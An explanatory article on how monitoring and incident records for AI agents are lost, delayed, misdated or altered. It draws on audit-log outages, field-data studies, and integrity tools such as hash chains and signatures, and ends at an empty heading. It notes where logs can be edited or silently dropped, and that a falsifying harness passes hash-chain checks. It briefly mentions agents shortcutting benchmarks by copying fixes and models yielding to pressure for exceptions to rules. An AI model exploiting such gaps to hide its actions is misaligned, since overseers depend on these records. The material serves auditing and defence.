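# Integrity, Timeliness and Loss of Incident and Monitoring Records in AI Deployments

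## What records AI deployments keep and how they can fail

Organisations that develop or operate AI systems keep records of how those systems behave. Most are monitoring records, which software writes automatically to log what a system received, produced or did, or what a monitoring program concluded. After a harmful or unintended event, people or software compile an incident record from the monitoring records and any other evidence they can find. Both kinds matter more now that companies deploy AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a mail account. An agent can take hundreds of actions that no person watches, and the records may be the only evidence of them afterwards. But records can go missing, arrive late, carry the wrong time or change after they are written, often without any visible sign.

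### The records behind one email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a firm lets an agent read, summarise and email documents from a folder, and states that a person approves every external email. On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an attachment to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window. Suppose the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed something it should not have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation. At least five records could bear on the complaint.

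| Record | Who writes it | Who can change or delete it | What it holds about the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its tool calls to the outside world | Whoever controls the machine or account that stores it | The request, the files read, the call that sent the email, the tool's reply |
| Monitor's verdict | A classifier or second language model that checks the agent's behaviour | The team that runs the monitor | A judgement, such as "possible disclosure", with a time and perhaps a score |
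| Mail gateway log | The server that outgoing mail passes through | The gateway's administrators or, in a hosted service, the provider | Sender, recipient, time, delivery status |
| Account audit log | The services that handle sign-ins, permissions and files | The operator of those services | Files opened, permissions granted, the account used |
| Incident record | People or software, afterwards | The organisation that maintains it | What happened, the harm, the suspected cause |

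The transcript holds the most detail and often has the weakest protection. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, keeps its transcripts as unencrypted text in the user's home directory, where, according to the documentation, "OS file permissions are the only protection". Anyone who controls that user account can edit or delete the files, and one setting stops Claude Code from writing them. GitHub by default copies sessions of its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, to the user's online account, so investigators have a second place to look. For business customers, it does this only if an administrator has enabled it. Users of other products may see much less. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ten provided detailed traces of their actions, six showed only summarised reasoning, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or just a notice at the rate limit.

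A monitor that reads the transcript misses whatever the transcript omits, but the gateway and the account services record the email from outside the harness, and they capture different things. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) pointed out that logs from the agent's deployer may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while logs from the tool's provider may reveal more about the tool's own effects. In Zhao's case, the agent's log contains the confirmation click, but the firm's policy requires a permission from the authorization server, which issues permissions to the agent. That server's log contains no permission for this email. A reader with only the agent's log could easily conclude that a person had properly approved the email.

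Incident records come last and often rest on little evidence. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts how a researcher found in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a firm's documents, sometimes opened a file without the access appearing in the audit log. The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry on the flaw, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), which draws on press coverage. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases generally depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to identify a cause. For agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) asks incident reporters to document the tools the agent actually used and keep track of the authentication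 tokens behind them.

### What the records are for

Records used for detection must arrive quickly enough for someone to step in. Investigators can wait longer but need more records, because they have to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what was responsible. Some operators also have a legal duty to log. In guidance on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They ask deployers to protect the logs and attach alerts to them. Logs this detailed contain sensitive user inputs, so they need their own security.

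Records can also be used to evaluate agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that outcomes alone do not show what an agent did. Most agent benchmarks report only a pass or a fail. An agent that understood the bug in a coding task gets the same score as one that copied the fix from the project's history, and an agent that made a syntax error gets the same score as one that deleted an entire branch of the code. The researchers recommend log analysis, the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs.

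The researchers analyzed logs from 13 models' runs on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk with 50 tasks. Language-model judges read the logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Half the tasks were faulty: nine had answers inconsistent with the agent's policy document, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise came from selection, because the search started with tasks that almost every agent failed. The researchers could not have told from the scores alone whether a task was faulty or an agent was weak. They also could not have seen that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when simulated customers pressed for an exception to the rules, because the two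 models scored about the same.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make reading transcripts unnecessary, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The cost of having language models read very long transcripts, and of checking their readings, is a harder objection, which they answer only in part. They argue that spotting a given behaviour in a transcript is easier than performing the task and cheaper than running more tests. Their method also requires a good record, and one of their principles is that the harness must not leave out significant parts of the run.

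### From the event to the reader

A record passes through six stages on its way to a reader: capture, a local buffer, transport, storage, retention and retrieval.

Software can fail to record an event when it happens. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a transcript that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions of this kind, or similar ones after calls with invalid arguments, in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with the model GPT-5.5. The researchers noticed them only because their test environment kept its own copy of the traffic. Across five harnesses, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But if an email agent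 ran on a harness with this fault and first tried to write to three addresses at once, the transcript would omit that attempt and show only the single call that followed.

Software often holds new log entries in memory or in a temporary file before passing them on in batches. A crash at that point destroys the latest entries, which describe the moments before the crash. Temporary working files can also be lost. Claude Code gives its model a scratch directory for drafts and intermediate results, and Anthropic warns that the operating system may clear it on a restart, so a draft email saved there could be lost.

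Collecting records from the systems that generate them adds delay. According to Practical 365, a site for administrators, individual servers generate most Microsoft 365 audit entries, and back-end services then collect them. Microsoft says entries for core services such as mail usually take 60 to 90 minutes to become available, but it doesn't guarantee a time. An investigator who searches half an hour after an email is sent may find no entry and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Google's *Data retention and lag times* says that, in rare cases, an event in the company's business services may never be reported.

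Records that arrive safely can still be lost in storage. For another email in Zhao's case, the agent's log records no permission, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour, so nobody can now establish whether a person approved the email. Zhao thinks the auditor should call the question undecidable and report the lost log as a separate finding, because a missing record does not show that nobody approved the email.

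Retention limits then remove records on schedule. If the recipient complained after 45 days, Claude Code with default settings would already have deleted the transcript of a command-line session, which it keeps for 30 days. Microsoft would still have the mail-delivery data, which it keeps for a fixed 90 days according to its *Message Trace FAQ in Exchange Online*, and the standard account audit logs, which it keeps for 180 days. The firm could prove that the email went out and from which account, but would have lost the best evidence of why the agent sent it.

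Searches can return wrong or incomplete results even when the stored records are intact. Microsoft's message trace stores only the identifier of the mail rule that applied to a message and looks up the rule's content when someone runs the search. If an administrator has since changed the rule from "Reject" to "Allow", the admin centre displays "Allow". Microsoft says large searches of the account audit log can also time out and miss results. It introduced a slower, more thorough search option in 2024.

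### Four properties of a reliable record

These failures damage four properties of records. A record is complete if it still contains every event that should have been recorded. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. It is timely if it is written, delivered and usable soon enough for its purpose, and accurately dated if the time it gives for an event is when the event took place. The email shows that a record can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

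Zhao describes an agent log that passes every check for tampering and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four from the same account. The log may be missing an entry, even if the other three arrived promptly with correct times, or a person using the agent's account may have sent the fourth email. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage (whether an action appears in the log at all) from fidelity (whether the log keeps enough fields to reconstruct it). A log that records "email sent" without the recipient covers the action but is nearly useless for investigating a complaint about the email.

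Only integrity fails if the transcript is complete, on time and correctly dated, but a week later someone with access to the file replaces the press address with the address of the firm's lawyer.

An otherwise perfect audit entry that becomes searchable after 90 minutes is too late for a monitor that was supposed to hold back an email, but it is still useful to investigators the next day. Nian and colleagues treat the delay before an auditor detects a violation as a measure of audit quality rather than a condition of auditability. That is reasonable for audits after the fact but would be the wrong standard for live monitoring.

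A clock error of a few seconds can make events appear in the wrong order. On 4 March, the agent in Zhao's case sends an email that complies with the policy. The authorization server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, it would have logged the approval at 10:02:16, and the compliant email would appear to have been sent before anyone approved it.

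### Hashes, signatures and append-only storage

Hashes help to protect the integrity of records. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. If the gateway and the agent's log hold the same hash for an attachment, both refer to the same file, and neither has to store the file to show this. In a hash chain, each log entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can still hide an edit by recomputing the chain, unless an outside party saved the chain's latest hash before the edit.

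A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the data and that the data have not changed since. The signature covers only the exact text that was signed, so a harness that holds the key can sign a log with an entry missing, and the signature will still be valid.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be altered or deleted. Its protection depends on who administers it, because an administrator who can switch the restriction off can then alter or delete entries.

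Nian and colleagues rank log protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. The ranking helps judge how readily an outsider can verify a log, but hashes and signatures only expose changes, while append-only storage prevents them. A signed file is also as easy to delete as any other. Deployed agent software has little of either kind of protection. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that thirteen kept no record with such protection. The other three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum.

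None of these techniques ensures that an entry is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and adding a made-up sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

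## What field data collection shows about missing, late and unreliable records

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so an investigator also needs to know how often entries were false, late or missing from the start. Measuring this requires a second record of the same events, which operators of AI systems often lack. Health and survey researchers have sometimes had one, such as data from a sensor hidden in a patient's diary or the patient cards used to compile a clinic's monthly totals. The error rates they found depend on the particular people and devices studied and do not predict how often AI logs fail, but many of the causes are the same.

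### Diaries filled in after the fact

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment on pain diaries, which Stone, Shiffman and colleagues reported in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (2002) and, in more detail, in *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003). They gave 80 patients with chronic pain either a paper diary or a handheld computer and asked them to make three entries a day at set times for 21 days. The paper diaries contained electronic recorders, which the researchers had installed secretly, according to American Family Physician (2002).

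Patients who kept paper diaries handed in cards with written times within 15 minutes of 90% of the assigned times. When the researchers compared those written times with data from recorders that logged when the diaries were in use, they could confirm only 11%. On 32% of all days, nobody opened the diary binder, yet the patients handed in cards for more than 90% of the entries due on those days. Patients who used a handheld computer, which stamped each entry with the time, completed 94% of their assigned entries.

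Entries like these are backfilled, meaning that someone wrote them after the event from memory or other data. The pain scores may still be roughly right. But researchers use diaries to avoid relying on memory, and someone who saw only the cards would have had no reason to doubt the entries.

Three of the five researchers disclosed, under competing interests in the 2002 paper, that they held positions at invivodata, which supplies electronic diaries. The electronic diary also had features meant to improve compliance, so the gap between 11% and 94% does not measure only the difference between paper and screens. The finding about the closed binders is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on comparing the two kinds of diary.

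*Use of daily electronic patient-reported outcome (PRO) diaries in randomized controlled trials* (Bingham, Gaich and colleagues, 2019) describes two trials of an arthritis drug, with 1,305 and 684 patients, that used a diary device from the same company. The device accepted entries only during a daily window of 5 hours and 45 minutes. Patients therefore couldn't fill in a week's entries just before a clinic visit, but missing the window left a gap in their records. Up to week 12, patients completed their diaries on 94% and 93% of the expected days. Several of the researchers worked for the drug company Eli Lilly.

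The researchers could explain many of the gaps because the devices kept logs. The most common reason for a missing entry on the first day of treatment was that the first alarm was not due until the next day, which affected 256 patients in one trial and 208 in the other. Other entries were missing because patients missed alarms, had a device with a nearly flat battery or received the device late. Without the logs, the researchers might have assumed these patients were too ill to answer.

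Completion also tends to fall over time. In *Evaluating User Compliance in Mobile Health Apps*, a 90-day study of a digital sleep diary, participants completed 67% of morning entries on average, but the rate fell from 98% at the start to 31% in the last days.

### Late entries and late deliveries

If a record reaches a server late, its author may have written it at once but been unable to send it, or may have written it hours later from memory. Telling these cases apart usually requires both the event time reported by the source and the receipt time recorded by a separate collector.

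In *Daily Patterns in the Timing of Medication and Supplement Intake*, Tran, Varshney and colleagues (2026) studied 26,069 adults who logged meals, medicines and supplements in a phone app for up to two weeks, producing about 2.1 million entries. Users could give an earlier time for something they had not logged on the spot, but they could not change or delete an entry after submitting it. For 15.31% of entries, the receipt time and the time the user gave differed by more than 15 minutes.

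To distinguish entries delayed by bad connections from backfilled ones, the researchers looked at the minute of each event time. Someone who logs a pill while taking it may record 8:03 or 8:17, whereas someone who reconstructs the time later is more likely to enter 8:15. The late entries clustered at five-minute marks, and their distribution differed from that of prompt entries by far more than chance would explain. The researchers classed late entries as probable backfills if they fell at minutes where the two distributions differed widely. These made up 37.78% of the late entries and 5.80% of all data.

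That figure is an inference, and some of the flagged entries are probably genuine. If the flagged minutes were the twelve five-minute marks in each hour, about 20% of promptly written entries would fall on them by chance. If f is the share of late entries that are backfilled, and everyone who backfills rounds the time, then f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.378. This makes f about 0.22, and backfilled entries only 3.4% of all data. The true figure would be higher if some people backfilled with unrounded times. Leaving out users who had only late entries barely changed the daily patterns, so the uncertainty mattered little for the study's purpose.

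Other signs can reveal backfilling. *Tailoring Mobile Data Collection for Intervention Research in a Challenging Context* (Lambert, Galindo and colleagues, 2022) describes Malakit, a project that gave malaria self-treatment kits to gold miners in and around French Guiana. Nine local health workers recorded visits on tablets. One, afraid of losing the tablet, made notes on paper and typed them in later. Project staff noticed because this worker consistently typed the kit numbers instead of scanning them, and because the recorded visits bunched together at the end of the working day. Typed numbers alone would have been weak evidence, since workers often had trouble scanning barcodes in dim light.

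### Wrong times from working devices

A nearly complete dataset can still contain unreliable dates and times. *Using Android and Open Data Kit Technology in Data Management for Research* (Maduka, Akpan and Maleghemi, 2017) describes a survey in which six interviewers used eight Android phones to collect data on 1,706 people in 601 households in the Niger Delta. Only two people had missing data, but 73 households (12.1%) had errors in the date or time recorded for the start or end of the interview.

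One phone with a wrong date setting caused 20 of these errors, and two more records had no start time. The remaining 51 occurred because the form required GPS coordinates, which the phones could not obtain on a day when the network was down. Interviewers had to keep the forms open and return the next day, so the recorded end times were a day late.

The researchers excluded the 73 households before calculating interview lengths. The median for the remaining 528 interviews was 25.7 minutes, but the longest apparently took 416.7 minutes, nearly seven hours. The researchers attribute such durations to the same GPS problem. Their check seems to have caught forms that stayed open overnight but missed some that stayed open for hours during the day.

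Large clock errors can be easier to catch than small ones. In the Malakit project, a tablet whose battery had been flat for a long time restarted with its date set to 1923. The form calculated a negative age for the participant and could not continue. Another tablet was set to a time zone that observed daylight saving, although the region did not. A check for impossible ages would not catch a one-hour error like this.

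Errors can also enter records after collection. Singh, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *National surveillance using mobile systems for health monitoring*, ran three national surveys on mobile phones in South Africa and found that date formats seemed to change when they merged data. If the day and month are swapped, any date in the first twelve days of a month still looks valid. Errors are easier to correct when they are followed up quickly. The South African team resolved errors in phone records within three days, compared with a delay of four weeks for paper forms. In Malakit, supervisors sometimes reached health workers so late that the workers no longer remembered the visit.

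How accurate a recorded time must be depends on the record's purpose. In *Validity of mobile electronic data capture in clinical studies* (von Niederhäusern, Saccilotto and colleagues, 2017), the parents of 17 children scored their child's pain at set intervals after a painkiller. At home, they completed 92.2% of the scheduled scores, all on the correct day, but only 71.9% of the scheduled scores were completed within the required time. The 71.9% figure is the relevant one for studying how a dose wears off, while the 92.2% figure would do for tracking recovery from day to day.

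### Losses that depend on what happened

Clinics that treat severely malnourished children in northern Nigeria report weekly totals by text message and monthly totals on paper. *Assessment of monitoring systems in the management of severe acute malnutrition* (Tuffrey, Mezger and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven months of reports from five states. On average, 7% of the weekly text reports were missing, and the worst facility was missing 37%. Slightly more than half arrived late, which health workers blamed mainly on the phone network. No monthly paper reports were missing, but the researchers found their data about as inaccurate as the data sent by text.

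The researchers also visited nine facilities and recounted one month's patient cards. The reporting system had recorded 29 children who died or dropped out, 6.5% of all who left treatment, while the cards showed 72, or 22%. The percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat because they imply different totals, about 446 departures in the reports and only 327 on the cards, and clinics had probably lost some cards. The counts alone differ by a factor of 2.5. Where a card's outcome was blank, the researchers had to infer it from the other entries.

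Staff often did not note absences, and they kept absent children's cards among the active ones. A child who recovers is at the clinic when staff record the result, but when a child dies at home, staff may never find out why the child is absent unless someone visits the home. This is selective loss, in which records are more likely to go missing for the events an investigator most needs to know about.

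Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which records are missing. Data are missing at random if, among records that match on everything still recorded (such as the site and the week), the chance of a record being missing does not depend on its missing content. Data are missing not at random if it does.

Suppose two sites handle 100 cases each, with 20 incidents at site A and 5 at site B. A bad connection at site A destroys half of its records regardless of what they contain. About 10 incidents survive among 50 records from A, and 5 among 100 from B. Pooling them gives 15 in 150, or 10%, although the true rate is 12.5%. But the rate at each site is still right, so an analyst who knows that both sites handled 100 cases can recover the true rate by averaging 20% and 5%. These data are missing at random, because the chance of losing a record depends only on its site.

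A single site with 1,000 cases, 100 of them incidents, might lose half of its incident records and a tenth of the others. That leaves 50 incidents among 860 records, so the incident rate appears to be 5.8% instead of 10%. An analyst can't tell from the surviving records that the two loss rates differ, and needs either outside evidence, such as the patient cards in Nigeria, or an assumption about how the losses occurred. More records from the same system would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

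Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022) review studies that prompt people for reports during the day in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. They warn that low completion rates undermine the advantage of choosing the moments at random.

Selective loss can be hard to prove even when two records cover the same period. In *Electronic versus paper diaries*, cancer patients receiving radiation therapy kept a paper diary and also reported through an automated telephone system. They recorded 40 doses of additional pain medication on the 98 days when they completed only the paper diary, and 2 doses on the 115 days when they completed only the telephone report. Patients may have skipped the call when they were in more pain, or the paper diary may have been better at capturing medication.

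### A sensor network that missed eruptions

Automatic recorders can also lose data selectively. *Fidelity and Yield in a Volcano Monitoring Sensor Network* (Werner-Allen, Lorincz and colleagues, 2006) describes 16 wireless sensors placed on Reventador, an active volcano in Ecuador, for 19 days in August 2005. Each sensor measured ground movement and sound 100 times a second and stored roughly the last 20 minutes. The radio link was too slow to transmit everything, so when at least 30% of the active sensors detected something within ten seconds, a base station downloaded the last minute of data from each sensor in turn.

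The network captured 229 events, all apparently genuine. For the median captured event, the base station obtained the full minute of data from 68.5% of the active sensors. Neither figure accounts for events the network missed.

The researchers also had two more sensitive seismic stations nearby. On one day these recorded 589 events, while the network triggered on 7. Many of the 589 were too weak for the cheaper sensors, and some occurred while the network was down. Of the remaining 136, the network detected only 7, or about 5%. The researchers mainly blame the detection settings, which they had chosen from experience at another volcano and did not adjust on site.

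The network also missed events because its sensors were designed to stop recording during a download, so that new data would not overwrite the event being retrieved. A download typically took about three minutes per sensor. The researchers had expected eruptions to be rare, but at Reventador they often came in quick succession, so recording one made the network more likely to miss the next. On the day of the comparison, 42 events fell within download periods. The researchers put this at 24% of the total, which fits the 174 strong events of that day rather than all 589. Near the end of the deployment, the network also lost contact with the sensor closest to the vent, most likely because a rock from an eruption had destroyed its antenna mast.

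Some sensors also reported times that were wrong by several hours, because a software fault occasionally produced false clock readings and the synchronisation program did not check the readings before using them. The researchers sent a restart command to correct this, but it triggered a different bug that disabled the whole network for three days.

They could correct the times afterwards because the base station had recorded when each sensor's status messages arrived. They discarded messages whose reported time differed by more than a second from the time implied by their arrival, then used the rest to work out when each measurement was taken. In a network six radio links deep, the error was at most 6.8 milliseconds in 90% of cases.

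### Correcting for reports that have not arrived yet

When reports arrive late, the most recent period always looks quieter than it was. Analysts can correct for this with a simple division:

estimated total = reports received so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive by this point

Calculating the share of reports that normally arrive by a given point requires both event times and receipt times from earlier periods, old enough for their late reports to have arrived. Suppose a company has received 30 reports about last week's incidents, and 60% of reports normally arrive by this point. The estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, so about 20 reports are probably still to come.

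Even if the 60% is right, chance affects the estimate. If there are really 50 reports and each independently has a 60% chance of having arrived, then more than nine times in ten the company will have between 24 and 36 of them, which gives estimates from 40 to 60. Very early estimates are much less reliable. At 10% arrival, each additional report adds ten to the estimate, and if no reports have arrived, the estimate is zero however many there really are.

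The correction fails when the usual delay changes. If an outage has reduced the share of reports received so far to 40%, the same 30 reports imply a total of 75. If publicity has led people to report sooner and the share is 80%, they imply about 38. The correction also doesn't account for reports that never arrive, because the historical share is based only on those that eventually did. In northern Nigeria, it could have adjusted for late text messages, but not for deaths that clinics left out of reports sent on time.

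Using a single share for all reports can also hide differences between kinds of incident. Suppose 80% of reports on minor incidents normally arrive by now, but only 30% of reports on serious incidents, which take longer to write up. If 24 of the 30 reports are on minor incidents and 6 are on serious ones, dividing each count by its own share gives 30 minor and 20 serious incidents. The total is still 50, but 40% of the incidents are serious, compared with 20% of the reports received so far.

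### Which lessons apply to AI records

Incident forms that people fill in resemble diaries and clinic reports. The software should automatically record when the form is written, and ask separately when the event happened and how the reporter knows. Incident forms should not have the strict entry window that suits a daily pain score, because a late account is far better than none. Required fields should accept "unknown", so that reporters who lack a detail don't delay the report or guess. Rounded times on late forms are normal and don't indicate dishonesty, but investigators should not use them to order events to the minute.

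A team that reports no incidents may have had none, or may have failed to notice or record some. Auditors can check a sample of the underlying monitoring records, much as Tuffrey and colleagues recounted patient cards. Tuffrey and colleagues also warn that performance indicators may get worse when data quality improves. A company that makes reporting easier should expect its incident count to rise at first, even if its systems are no less safe.

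Automatic logs don't rely on people, who tire and round times from memory, so the five-minute test and the falling completion of the sleep diary don't apply to them directly. The volcano network is a closer comparison. Its recorder was least reliable when activity was highest, and an agent that suddenly makes thousands of tool calls could make a log less reliable in a similar way. Operators can also copy the comparison with the seismic stations by checking a monitor against a fuller record of one ordinary day, because a monitor with no false alarms may still miss most of what it is meant to detect.

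Regular status messages are also worth copying. The volcano sensors sent one every ten seconds, which helped the researchers tell a sensor that had stopped reporting from a quiet period on the volcano. If an AI log contains entries only when an agent acts, readers can't tell whether a gap means that logging failed or that the agent was idle. Logs of restarts, full buffers and failed transfers would help explain gaps, as the device logs did in the arthritis trials.

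Some records fall between the two groups. If a language model writes an incident summary from a transcript the next day, the summary is a backfilled record even though it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It should include both the time of writing and the time of the incident.

These rates do not carry over to incident or monitoring records. The 11% rate of genuine diary entries reflects a demanding schedule for people in chronic pain, and the 12.1% figure from the Niger Delta depended heavily on one phone and one day's network failure. The tests for backfilling also work best on people who are not trying to defeat them, since someone falsifying an incident form can easily enter 8:07 instead of a rounded time such as 8:15.

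## How monitoring records are lost by accident

An automatic log can stop recording without affecting the system it covers. Customers can still sign in, agents can still run, and the only symptom is missing entries in a log that few people read on an ordinary day. OpenAI lost about three months of some customers' audit records this way.

### OpenAI's missing audit events

Businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software manage their accounts on its API Platform. The platform's audit log covers administrative changes, such as the creation of an access key or the removal of a user. An investigator could use it to find out who issued the key that an agent used, but it would not show what the agent did.

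According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the company split one large service into several smaller ones in November 2025. A service needed a setting for Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, to publish audit events. One of the new services lacked this setting, so it kept handling requests for the functions it had taken over but dropped their audit events.

A second, unrelated fault disrupted monitoring of the publishing path. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of audit events and learned of the loss from customers. It opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026. Engineers easily diagnosed the fault from messages about failed writes to Kafka, and they had deployed a fix by 19:04.

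Customers noticed a different gap much sooner, with the first complaint coming after two days. In a forum thread, *Unable to see any log entries in OpenAI Dashboard*, developers complained that the dashboard had shown no new records of their API calls since about 15 November 2025. One developer's entries were arriving four days late, and another later wrote that logs were arriving almost in real time again. Developers check those records while they work, but an audit log may go unread until there is a dispute.

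The audit failure affected 18 types of event:

- the creation, updating and deletion of API keys, projects and service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people)
- the addition, updating and deletion of users
- the sending, acceptance and deletion of invitations
- updates to an organisation's settings
- the updating and deletion of rate limits, which cap how heavily a customer can use the models

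OpenAI then tried to rebuild the missing entries. On 20 February it asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to its databases, but Azure had none available. OpenAI's own systems for copying database changes had not kept the full history either. On 22 February OpenAI began restoring some of the entries from the data it still had.

A database usually stores the current state. If it contains a key and its creation date, an engineer can infer the creation event, but the key's earlier settings may be gone. For all six types of update, OpenAI could rebuild only the latest one for each item. If someone raised a project's rate limit in December and restored the old value in January, the rebuilt log would contain only the January change.

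The rebuilt entries also lack the actor field, which identified the user or service account behind each change and, for changes made in a signed-in session, the IP address, the browser and technical fingerprints of the connection. OpenAI had stored these details only in the audit events. An investigator can still see that a key appeared on a certain day, but often needs the actor to tell an administrator's routine work from an intruder's.

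Recovering an agent's identity from other evidence is generally difficult. Nian and colleagues tested a method that uses signals in the output of several cooperating agents to work out which agent produced each part. With all agent identifiers removed, it achieved 21.5% to 24.5% attribution, compared with 0 to 4.2% for the baseline methods. The method requires the auditor to already hold a registry, and it cannot show whether an agent followed a policy.

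OpenAI has since changed its software so that publishing errors produce error metrics, and has checked that the services responsible for audit events are logging correctly. It has also added separate monitoring for unexpected falls in the volume of each event type. These measures should shorten any future loss of records. OpenAI is also adding actor details to the database objects, which would help engineers restore lost records. But unless the database also keeps its history, those details may identify only the last person to change an item.

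### Earlier losses at Microsoft and Cloudflare

Microsoft lost several weeks of customers' security logs in September 2024 after a fix for a bug in the log collection service triggered another bug in its monitoring agents (small programs that gather logs, not AI agents). From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of these programs failed to upload their data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, the source for this account, is based on the company's preliminary review.

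The problem was discovered on 5 September. Two weeks later, engineers began periodically restarting the programs or their servers, which only partly helped. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the company had dealt with the problem by rolling back a service change. Some of the data could not be recovered.

The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins, and Sentinel, which raises security alerts. Sentinel and other security products receive logs from Entra, so missing sign-in records could prevent alerts in those products. In a notice to customers quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft dated the fault to 2–19 September. The security company Mitiga lists gaps that lasted until 3 October for Sentinel and Azure Monitor, so an investigator would have to check the dates for each service separately. Microsoft said the fault had not interrupted any service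 that customers use. Because signing records were missing, Microsoft billed users of its Trusted Signing service too little.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports that on 14 November 2024 it lost about 55% of the log entries it was due to send customers over roughly 3.5 hours (Cloudflare, 2024). It typically sends about 4.5 trillion entries a day, so the loss was about 360 billion entries, assuming average traffic.

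When Cloudflare made a change to support an additional dataset, a bug produced a blank configuration for the program that forwards logs, which in effect meant that no customer wanted logs forwarded. Engineers reversed the change in under five minutes. But the program had a failsafe that responded to the missing configuration by sending every customer's logs. Cloudflare had designed the failsafe when it had far fewer customers, on the reasoning that too many logs are better than none.

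The next system created a separate buffer for each customer whose logs it received. It normally managed about a million buffers and suddenly had 40 million. Nobody had configured its safeguards against this kind of overload, and engineers had to reset and restart the system completely. Cloudflare had not regularly tested whether its systems could handle the failsafe. It now plans regular overload tests, alongside its existing tests for the loss of a data centre.

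All three companies lost records after changing their own systems, so it is sensible to count events before and after a planned migration or update.

### Two writers and one file

A single file can also lose records while every program involved appears to work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which separate components propose, approve and carry out an agent's actions, and each step adds a line to a shared ledger. The ledger contained every required record when the steps ran one after another, but records vanished without an error when several writers added lines at the same time.

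| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing ran the test with the programming language Python on Windows 11, which suggests a likely cause. In a report to Python's developers, izbyshev (2020) explained that a program appending to a file on Windows first moves to the end of the file and then writes in a separate operation. Another program can act between the two operations.

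Suppose the ledger is 1,000 bytes long, and writers A and B each want to add a record of 200 bytes.

1. A looks for the end of the file and finds it at byte 1,000.
2. B does the same. A has not written anything yet, so B also finds the end at byte 1,000.
3. A writes its record, and the file now ends at byte 1,200.
4. B writes its record at byte 1,000, on top of A's.

Both writers receive confirmation that the write succeeded, and the file contains a well-formed line where A's record used to be. If B's record were 150 bytes long, the last 50 bytes of A's would remain after it as a fragment. Jing found 12 such torn lines. The program that read the ledger silently skipped malformed lines, so a reader would have missed these too unless a separate check counted them.

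A hash chain might not reveal the loss. If A and B both looked up the last entry before either wrote, both new records contain that entry's hash. Whichever record survives fits the chain, and the next record links to it.

The developers of the version control program Git met the same problem when several processes wrote to one trace file on Windows. They worked around a failing test in 2017, but more tests failed before *mingw* (Sixt, 2018) fixed the cause. The fix opens the file with a Windows permission that only lets a program add data at the end. The operating system then finds the end and writes in a single step, so no other process can write in between. Linux and other POSIX systems guarantee the same for files opened in append mode. POSIX still allows a write to stop partway, though izbyshev notes that on a local disk this happens in practice only if the disk is full or faulty.

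A lock also prevents the race. A writer takes the lock, finds the end of the file, writes the whole record and releases the lock, while other writers wait. Microsoft (2015) points out that append-only access does not return the position where a record was written, so a program that needs the position should use a lock.

Jing combined a lock with a single write for each record and fsync, an instruction to the operating system to put the data on disk before continuing. Losses fell to zero with one, two, four and eight writers, in five repetitions of each. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, but Jing measured the three changes together, so the lock alone may slow writes much less. Fsync protects against a power cut, because an operating system may report a write as complete while the data are still in memory, but it does not stop writers from overwriting each other.

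Jing's percentages come from a stress test of one program on one computer, so they don't establish typical loss rates. But they show that a ledger can pass every test with one agent and then start losing records when a company runs several at once.

### Full buffers and crashes

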